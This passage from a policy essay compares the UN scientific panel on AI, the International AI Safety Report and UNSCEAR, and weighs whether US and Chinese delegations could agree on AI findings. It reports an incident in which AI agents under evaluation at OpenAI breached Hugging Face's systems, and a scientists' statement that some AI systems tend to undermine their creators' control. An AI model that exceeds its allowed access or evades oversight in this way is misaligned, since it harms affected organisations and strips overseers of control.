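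The American delegate called the panel, and the yearly meeting at which governments discuss its work, a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not "attempt to regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition in this century. According to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, she also said the United States would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence, and was concerned about "the nontransparent way" the UN had picked the panel's members. This matched earlier American policy: in September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told the Security Council that his government rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

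The panel cannot regulate anything and may not recommend that others do, so the charge of overreach is weak. The complaint about selection is stronger. The criteria were public, but UN officials narrowed 2,600 applicants to a shortlist of forty, and governments could vote only on the list as a whole.

Ukraine had a similar difficulty. It supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, a managing director at the state-owned bank Sberbank. With a single vote on all forty, it could not oppose him alone, so it abstained. (It has no say over Russia's delegates to UNSCEAR either.)

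China supports the panel. At the February meeting its delegate asked the members to treat capacity-building, meaning help for poorer countries to develop and use AI, as a "core issue". No American delegate spoke at the co-chairs' briefing to the Assembly in June, which is transcribed in the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). The Chinese delegate said there that the United Nations should lead the global governance of AI and that the world did not want an "AI Iron curtain", presumably a reference to American limits on exports of advanced chips. The delegate asked for "scientific neutrality" but also for "practical, effective, and actionable" recommendations, although one of the co-chairs had explained about an hour earlier that the panel makes no recommendations because they would quickly politicise it.

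The United States opposed the panel partly because it feared the panel would lead to rules. China hoped for advice that the panel is not allowed to give.

### Who the forty are

Both American members are professors of computer science, Vipin Kumar at the University of Minnesota and Martha Palmer at the University of Colorado Boulder. One of the two Chinese members, Wang Jian, founded Alibaba Cloud and since 2023 has directed Zhejiang Lab, a research institute backed by the provincial government. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists no employer for the other, Song Haitao. Fudan University's *UN Unveils 40 Candidates for the International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes him as president of the Shanghai Institute of AI. Li's *Candidates for UN's AI panel include two Chinese scientists* (2026) describes him as a dean at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence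 Research Institute. The two institutes are probably the same.

The United States and China look equal under the limit of two members per nationality, but the United States leads when members are counted by employer. According to the UN's biographies, eleven of the forty have posts at American universities or at American technology companies and their subsidiaries. They include an Iranian at Carnegie Mellon, a Senegalese and a Latvian at Princeton, and a German at Meta. The biographies list no member from a third country at a Chinese institution.

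This might have reassured an American government worried about authoritarian influence. But none of the eleven represents the US government, which can still ignore any finding they accept.

The same count gives more support to the worry about industry. Four members work mainly for Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. Oweke questions whether the panel can stay free of these companies' influence. But much of the evidence about the most capable models is inside such companies, just as much of the evidence on fallout was inside government programmes in 1955. People with access to it are useful if they are allowed to share what they know.

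### How the forty adopted a text

The members met for the first time on 3 March 2026 and elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in his field, and Ressa is a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. On 1 July the members released a preliminary report, which Ressa told United Nations correspondents had taken about a month and a half to write. Seven working groups drafted the sections, and every member could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. A smaller group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, handled urgent editing.

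At a retreat in Madrid in April, the members discussed what to do if one of them objected so strongly to a conclusion that the whole report was at risk. They agreed that everyone would read the finished text and decide whether to sign off. A member who refused could not stop the majority from publishing, but could have the disagreement stated at the end of the report. Bengio told the Assembly that nobody had used this option.

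The Belgians on UNSCEAR would have benefited from such a rule in 2013. But the absence of dissents does not show that all forty panel members agreed. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) described its report as a "broad consensus" in the disclaimer and said that it did not expect any member to endorse every point. The members also affirmed their "broad, but not unilateral" (presumably "unanimous") agreement. Readers cannot tell which points some members doubted.

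Ressa acknowledged that forty scientists who must agree "build toward the center", so governments were getting "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She also said that differences between nations had not been the hardest part. As co-chair she had reason to stress this, but the panel included members from Russia, Iran, Israel, China and the United States, and none of them recorded a dissent.

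The subject matter made agreement easier. Some findings were measurements that few would dispute, such as estimates that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15 per cent. In other findings, the panel said that scientists could not yet tell whether productivity gains in particular tasks would add up to gains for whole economies, and that forecasts differed because they relied on different assumptions. Military AI, on which American and Chinese members would have had the most trouble agreeing, was outside the panel's mandate.

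The ban on recommendations left some room for interpretation. The panel wrote in its summary that realising AI's benefits while minimising its risks "requires good governance", and that using it safely in education and mental health would take dedicated investments and policies. These sentences are conditional, rather like paragraph 54 of UNSCEAR's 1958 report, but come close to advice. The people presenting the report went further. Guterres told governments "do not wait", and Ressa had already told the Assembly that the window to act was open and that the panel was asking it to act.

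### The first thematic brief

A yearly report on AI goes out of date quickly. At the launch, Ressa cited Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 very hard questions, on which the best score had risen from 8 to 45 per cent in sixteen months. The panel's figures ran only to May, which she said "already feels like a while ago" in this field.

Thematic briefs let the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI respond faster. The first, released on 21 September 2026, covered an incident that summer. AI agents, which can plan and act towards a goal with little supervision, had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while under evaluation at OpenAI. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), summarises the findings. Bengio said three conditions for losing control of AI had come together outside a laboratory: a misaligned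 goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it.

The panel concluded that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could reliably control AI agents, especially more capable ones. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as evidence of safety either. UNSCEAR handled low doses of radiation in much the same way in 1958.

The brief was a harder test than the July report because it dealt with the conduct of a named American company. Oweke notes that briefs also get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, and the panel published this one as an "advance unedited version". One member, Qinghua Lu of Australia, said in the press release that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". That is a recommendation in the ordinary sense, though it was her own statement and not a formal finding.

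### Doubts about its independence

A week after the July report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued that the panel had not shown it was independent, though they stressed that they had no evidence of capture (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*). One of them, Virginia Dignum, had sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel.

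They objected first to how the panel handled disagreement. Its task includes documenting where scientists disagree, but they thought it had smoothed over the differences and had not explained how it settled the content when there was no consensus. Bengio had partly answered this in June by describing the sign-off rule to the Assembly, though this was a spoken answer rather than a published procedure. In February, Britain had asked the members to agree on and publish rules for handling differences of opinion, and in June it was still asking whether they would publish their methods.

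Funding was another concern. The panel named its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund rooted in technology wealth. It did not say how much each had given or on what conditions. The members disclose their interests to the United Nations, but Tucker and colleagues found no individual declarations in the report. This criticism is easy to accept, because publishing the amounts and declarations would take little effort. Japan's payment to UNSCEAR before the Fukushima report had drawn similar criticism.

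They also noticed that the panel criticised AI developers' safety tests but relied on developers' evidence for many of its claims about capabilities. The panel could hardly have avoided this, though it could have explained how it allowed for bias. Finally, they asked why the most advanced models and catastrophic risks got so much more space than the everyday harms of existing systems, and suggested that the emphasis matched the research interests of prominent members. They may be right, but unless the panel explains how its members ranked the topics, outsiders cannot tell whether the emphasis reflects scientific judgement or the panel's membership.

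Independence from the United Nations is also incomplete. According to Oweke, governments did not want to leave the secretariat to the UN's digital office, which has its own policy aims, but that office coordinates the secretariat. The United Nations says that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the findings do not need UN approval.

### The International AI Safety Report

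The older of the two bodies began at Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The British government commissioned Bengio to lead a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI (systems that can do many tasks). An interim version appeared in May 2024. The first full edition followed in January 2025, ahead of a summit in France, according to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. The second full edition came out in February 2026.

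Bengio chairs a team of independent experts who write the report. A separate advisory panel, with nominees from more than thirty countries and international organisations, comments on the drafts. The advisers can press for changes, but the writers, led by the chair, have full discretion over the content. Governments can therefore see the text early and correct mistakes, but they cannot veto it and do not commit themselves to its findings.

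The United States had supported the 2025 edition, but Bengio confirmed to Time magazine that it had declined to back the 2026 edition, although American officials had commented on earlier drafts. The US government gave no public reason. The writers published the 2026 edition anyway, with backing from Britain, China and the European Union, among others. Nine days later, the United States voted against the UN panel's membership.

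On UNSCEAR, an American refusal to consent could have delayed the report or forced the others to change it. In this case it did neither, but no American nominee had endorsed the findings, so officials in Washington could disregard them more easily.

The two AI bodies are less separate than their structures suggest. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and Ressa called the safety report a very significant source for the UN panel, which cited the 2026 edition. A government should not treat agreement between the two as independent confirmation. The same was true in 1958, when some of the scientists behind the American and British radiation reports also sat on UNSCEAR.

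### The three bodies compared

| | UN panel on AI | International AI Safety Report | UNSCEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who nominates the experts | Governments or the candidates themselves; the Secretary-General proposes a list and the Assembly appoints | The chair leads the writers; governments and international organisations nominate the advisers | Each member state's government |
| Whom the experts represent | Nobody but themselves | The writers represent no government; the advisers are government or organisation nominees | Their governments |
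| Who adopts the text | The members, by broad consensus | The writers, led by the chair | The national delegations, by consensus |
| Whether governments may object | They can question the co-chairs in the Assembly but cannot change the text | Their nominees can comment but cannot block | Yes, and one formal objection can hold up a text |
| How often reports appear | Every year, with thematic briefs in between | About once a year, with shorter updates | A short report every year, and major scientific reports less often |

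Only UNSCEAR requires government representatives to accept the text before publication. The two AI bodies can publish even if a government objects, and in 2026 both published without the support of the United States, where companies build many of the most capable models.

The UN panel expects to have its next annual report ready for a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027. The Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms during a wider review of its digital agreements at the session that begins that September. Governments that want a larger role in choosing the experts, or a smaller panel budget, can ask for it then.

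## Could American and Chinese delegations agree on AI?

An AI committee modelled on UNSCEAR would let the American and Chinese governments each choose a delegation, and would publish only what neither formally opposed. The agreement on radiation depended on seats for both the United States and the Soviet Union, delegates who had access to the evidence, common units, and a mandate that excluded policy. Some of these conditions would be much harder to arrange for AI.

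### Seats for both rivals

In 1955 the United States kept the People's Republic of China out of UNSCEAR. Today China would probably join a similar AI body, but it is less certain that the United States would. The United States objected to the UN's AI panel because of how officials had picked the experts and because authoritarian governments might influence the results. National delegations would address the first objection, since the United States would name its own scientists, but they would strengthen the second. The panel's two Chinese members serve as individuals, whereas a Chinese delegation would speak for its government and could hold up a report.

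The American delegation could also hold up a report, which may be the best argument for the United States to join. In September 2026 the UN panel published findings about an incident at OpenAI without needing any government's consent. Since the United States cannot stop others from assessing its companies, it might prefer a body in which it can at least object.

The other members would have good reason to offer the United States generous terms. If the Soviet Union had stayed out of UNSCEAR in 1955, Swedish and Japanese laboratories could still have measured Soviet fallout, but foreign laboratories have no such way to study an unreleased American model.

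### Evidence in company hands

State nomination helped UNSCEAR get data mainly because governments had collected it. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) points out that much of the most current information about AI belongs to private companies. It includes their test results and statistics on how people use their systems. An American delegate would have no automatic right to any of it. The government could appoint company researchers as advisers, but their employers would still decide what they could disclose.

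A recent case shows how little evidence a developer might release. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, had unusual access to the AI developer Anthropic when it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR freely published its broadest conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. A Chinese delegate asked to sign those conclusions would be in much the same position as the Soviet seismologists faced with American test data in 1959.

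Anthropic's reason for the redactions would also give a delegation reason to withhold information. Competitors can learn how far ahead a developer is from a figure for how much its unreleased model speeds up research, and the details behind the figure may help them catch up. UNSCEAR's delegations could report the radiation dose from milk without teaching anyone how to build a bomb.

Released models are easier to study, though less so for China than for the United States. METR has tested several Chinese models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). Anyone with enough computers can run these models and repeat the tests. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private and do not offer their services in China. American delegates could therefore check most claims about Chinese models, but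 Chinese delegates would find it much harder to check claims about American ones.

Pouget and colleagues suggested that trusted intermediaries collect data from companies, then filter, combine and anonymise it before scientists see it. They thought the AI safety institutes that several governments have set up could do this. This approach would work for totals, such as the number of attempted cyberattacks all developers detected in a year. But if a claim about one model were disputed, a delegation would still have to trust the intermediary's summary.

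### Units for capability but not for harm

UNSCEAR had a unit of measurement for each step in estimating leukaemia cases from strontium-90 on the ground, and the delegations' disagreements were mostly about the last step.

The closest AI equivalent of the millicurie is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which regulators can count fairly well. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed treaty proposals that would regulate models above a set number of operations. The proposed limits ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵, a ten-thousand-fold difference. Better algorithms also let developers train equally capable models with fewer operations, so some researchers would revise the limit as often as every couple of months. The count is closer to a measure of the debris a bomb releases than of the dose a person receives, because it measures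 what went into training a model rather than the model's effects on people.

Tests of what models can do come closer to measuring the effect, but rewording a question can change a model's score considerably. Scholefield and colleagues also write that failing a test for dangerous abilities is more informative than passing one. A model that fails a biology test is probably of little use to someone making a biological weapon, but one that answers the questions correctly may still be unable to help a novice in a laboratory.

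There is no agreed method for the remaining step, which is to estimate harm from what an AI system is able to do. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts and compares two leading proposals. One takes an attack scenario and estimates how often people would attempt it, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they would do. The other maps many linked causes to estimate whether a threat will cross a set limit. If two teams used different structures to model the same danger, their answers would be hard to compare.

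Attributing harm was difficult in 1958 too, because scientists could not tell a cancer caused by fallout from any other cancer. But they could compare the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, who had received large doses, with less exposed people. Jackson and colleagues expect the comparison group for AI to disappear, because as more attackers use AI in ways that leave no obvious trace, it will become harder to find out how often attacks succeed without it.

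American and Chinese delegations could probably agree on a table of AI capabilities. They would have trouble producing even a wide range for the number of victims, because they would first have to agree on the equation for estimating it.

### Findings without policy, and neutral testers

A ban on recommendations is easy to copy, and the UN panel already has one. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, argue that separating assessment from regulation helped UNSCEAR keep its credibility amid political tension and became a model for later bodies. (They also credit it with stable funding, which the cancelled session of 2002 contradicts.)

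The separation would be harder to maintain for AI. UNSCEAR describes radiation doses without weighing the economic benefits of nuclear technology. With AI, the ability that makes a product useful is often the same one that makes it dangerous. A model that finds flaws in software can help a company repair them, but it can also help a criminal or an army break in. A committee that excluded military AI would still have to decide whether a test of hacking skill was a military matter. It could follow UNSCEAR's approach to nuclear weapons by studying the effects on civilians, whatever the source, and leaving the weapons themselves to others.

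An AI committee could probably do without neutral diplomats, as UNSCEAR largely did, but neutral testers would be more useful. Sweden's most valuable contribution in the 1950s was arguably its measurements. If a British or Singaporean laboratory ran the same tests on American and Chinese models, each delegation would have at least one set of results that its rival had not produced. The laboratory would need the companies' permission and a lot of computing power. It would also need to convince Beijing that a close partner of the United States could be impartial.

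### What scientists from both countries have signed

American and Chinese scientists have already agreed on quite strong statements, though mostly as private individuals. In July 2025 a group that included Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, met in Shanghai. They declared that some AI systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. They asked developers to provide assurances of safety, and governments to agree on "red lines" that AI must not cross and on ways to verify compliance.

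The first part of that statement is a finding, and the second is the kind of recommendation that UNSCEAR's delegates refused to make in 1958. The Shanghai signatories could make it because their signatures did not bind their governments. They had also chosen to take part, and scientists who thought the danger exaggerated were unlikely to come. If governments chose the delegates instead, one government might well send a sceptic.

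A larger meeting in Singapore that April produced an agreed list of research priorities, known as the Singapore Consensus. Its participants included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and academics from Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They sorted the research into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and controlling them after release. Agreeing on priorities was probably easier than agreeing on findings, because people can want the same question studied while expecting opposite answers.

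No American or Chinese member dissented from the UN panel's July 2026 report, which is better evidence because it contains findings. But none of those members needed a government's approval.

Official agreement has been less consistent. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Three months later, China signed the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, but the United States declined to. Scientists from the two countries evidently can agree on a text, but it is much less clear that both governments would let them do so officially.

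### An illustrative estimate

The example below applies UNSCEAR's method of conditional estimates to AI. It is an illustration and not a forecast.

METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. In July, the UN panel had put the doubling time at four to seven months, according to Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026).

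The 27 hours is the time a skilled person would need, and a model usually works several times faster. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the measurements mostly cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks have clear instructions and results that a computer can score. The people METR timed had about as much background knowledge as a new freelancer, so someone already familiar with a project might be quicker.

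If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, then:

horizon after 12 months = 27 hours × 2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months)

| Doubling time | Doublings in 12 months | Horizon, starting from 27 hours | If the starting figure is 2.3 times too high | If it is 2.3 times too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 3.3 | 272 hours | 118 hours | 626 hours |
| 4 months | 3 | 216 hours | 94 hours | 497 hours |
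| 7 months | 1.7 | 89 hours | 39 hours | 204 hours |

The last two columns apply a result from *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong. If METR's timings were all off by the typical difference in working speed between two people, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

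An error that multiplies every model's time horizon by the same amount cancels out when scientists compare one model with the next, as the risk per rem did in UNSCEAR's 1962 comparisons with natural radiation. Two delegations that could not agree on whether the horizon was 12 hours or 60 might still agree on how fast it was growing. But ErnestScribbler notes that METR may have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could bias the growth rate too.

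Sceptical delegates would have other objections. Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 earlier tasks and 26 models and found that multiplying task length by the same factor does not add the same amount of difficulty each time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for the models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Going from 27 hours to 270 might be harder still.

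Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such extrapolations with data on the tasks that staff at OpenAI and Google give to AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, he found horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, while estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. His results are a good reason to print the kind of task next to a horizon, though they do not refute the 27-hour figure, which applies to tidier tasks and a lower success rate.

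With those qualifications, both delegations could probably accept this sentence:

METR estimates that public AI models succeed half the time on software tasks that have checkable answers and would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. After a year, that limit would be about 89 hours if it doubled every seven months, or about 270 hours if it doubled every 3.6 months. The committee does not know whether either rate will continue.

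Delegates who expect progress to slow and those who expect it to speed up could both sign the sentence. It mentions no country, harm or policy, and it covers only models that are already public. The Chinese delegation's most likely objection would be to the source. METR publishes its data and analysis code but keeps some of its tasks private, so outsiders can check its calculations but can't repeat every test. Naming METR in the sentence would help, much as UNSCEAR kept its Japanese rice figures separate from its American and British milk figures. Adding a second estimate, based on tasks written by Chinese scientists, would help more.

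They could not both accept this one:

> Within a year, American models will do almost seven weeks of work unaided. This will give the United States a decisive lead over China as long as it restricts exports of advanced chips.

It assumes the faster rate, and it uses a result measured at 50 percent success on software tasks to predict how AI will do at work in general. Careful scientists from either country could object to both. Their governments would disagree about the rest. By accepting it, Chinese delegates would endorse the argument for a policy aimed at their own country. Some American officials would be glad to see it in print, but their delegation might then have to support it with evidence about unreleased models. Deleting the words about chips would not be enough, because an agreed finding of a decisive lead would still affect the dispute over exports, just as the count of doubtful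 earthquakes affected the dispute over inspections in 1959.

### Speed, consent and two-thirds votes

UNSCEAR adopted its first report 27 months after its first session began. In that time, an AI time horizon that doubled every seven months would grow about fourteenfold, and one that doubled every 3.6 months would grow about 180-fold. Capability figures from the first draft of an AI report written at that pace would be badly out of date by the final draft.

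Pouget and colleagues concluded in 2024 that no single body could be fast, expert and acceptable to every government, and proposed two. Scientists and officials would write a broad report together over several years under the United Nations, and governments would approve the summary, as they do for the IPCC. Pouget and colleagues thought the negotiation would be valuable in itself, because the officials who took part would go on to make policy. Independent scientists, hosted by another organization, would write a second report at least once a year, covering only the most advanced AI. The two bodies could share advisers and run joint events, but neither would wait for the other, so that a dispute in one would not delay both.

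Governments now have two fast reports by scientists, from the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report, but no slow one that they have adopted themselves. A committee of national delegations on AI could produce one, though Pouget and colleagues did not favour UNSCEAR as the model for it. They thought, with good reason, that UNSCEAR suited a stable science, a subject without economic questions and a membership of only 31 countries. But they were wrong to consider it a light form of government involvement, in which governments review drafts without approving them, because the governments' own delegations have to adopt the text.

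Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) wanted to avoid the consensus rule. Their *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, written while governments were still negotiating the panel, called for a committee of 15 to 20 experts with no current ties to government or industry. The committee would draft an annual report covering every credible position, and a council of 40 member states would approve it, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds vote. The council could also change the wording by a two-thirds vote, and any member could add a footnote of dissent. Their main reason was speed, since a single government could not hold up the report. They also expected states to pay more attention to a report the states themselves had approved.

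The right to add footnotes is the best part of this plan. Ireland's representative used a similar right in 2024 to record a concern that the interim AI safety report was "excessively negative", and the report came out anyway.

The power to amend is more dangerous. In 1958 the United States and its treaty allies held ten of UNSCEAR's fifteen seats, exactly two-thirds. If a two-thirds vote had been enough to amend the text, they could together have rewritten any sentence and left the Soviet Union to dissent in a footnote. The Soviet Union would then have had little reason to stay. In a council of forty, 27 votes would be enough. If the seats matched the membership of the United Nations, the bloc of 134 developing countries would hold about 28 of them. The bloc seldom agrees on everything, but an American government that already distrusts the United Nations would quickly notice that it had enough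 votes. Morse and colleagues wanted the leading AI countries on the council because its credibility would suffer without them, yet their voting rule gives those countries less reason to join.

Tony Oweke, who negotiated for that bloc, writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that too much government involvement damages the credibility of the science, while scientists who work completely apart from governments may produce findings that no government can use. The climate and biodiversity panels handle this by letting governments help set the questions and review the drafts while experts remain responsible for the conclusions. The drawback is that each cycle takes three to seven years. Oweke also notes that both panels have an assembly of all their member states to decide procedure, whereas governments could not agree on detailed rules for the UN's AI panel and left them vague.

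The IPCC's division of labour would suit an AI committee better than a two-thirds vote on wording. Every few years, delegations could agree on the questions, the tests and the format of the results. Technical staff could then publish new figures in that format every few months without asking for consent each time. A government that objected to a figure could attach a note but could not block publication.

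### When delegations would do better, and when worse

Delegations would have an advantage over independent experts if governments held the evidence or were willing to demand it. Suppose an AI agent broke into hospitals in both countries. The police, the companies and the national security agencies would have the records, and independent experts could not order anyone to hand them over. If both governments wanted to know what had happened, each could release part of the evidence and check the other's. Delegations might also be useful for agreeing on testing methods, because a government that had accepted a test in advance would find it harder to reject an unwelcome result.

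Both uses can work only if neither side has to give up much by accepting the answer, each side can check the results, and both governments want the report to exist. For now, the two sides can check only results from public models or from tests by a laboratory that both trust. The Soviet Union wanted UNSCEAR's casualty estimates badly enough to accept a Western majority, and it is hard to name an AI finding that the United States and China both want as much.

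Independent experts would do better than national delegations at assessing the newest models' capabilities, making forecasts, and judging a named company's conduct. These subjects change quickly, and an honest answer may embarrass one of the two governments or show that its companies are behind. An expert panel can publish its findings and record who disagreed. If a committee needed both delegations' consent, either could block a finding by asking for more evidence, and the companies would have replaced the model by the time the evidence arrived.
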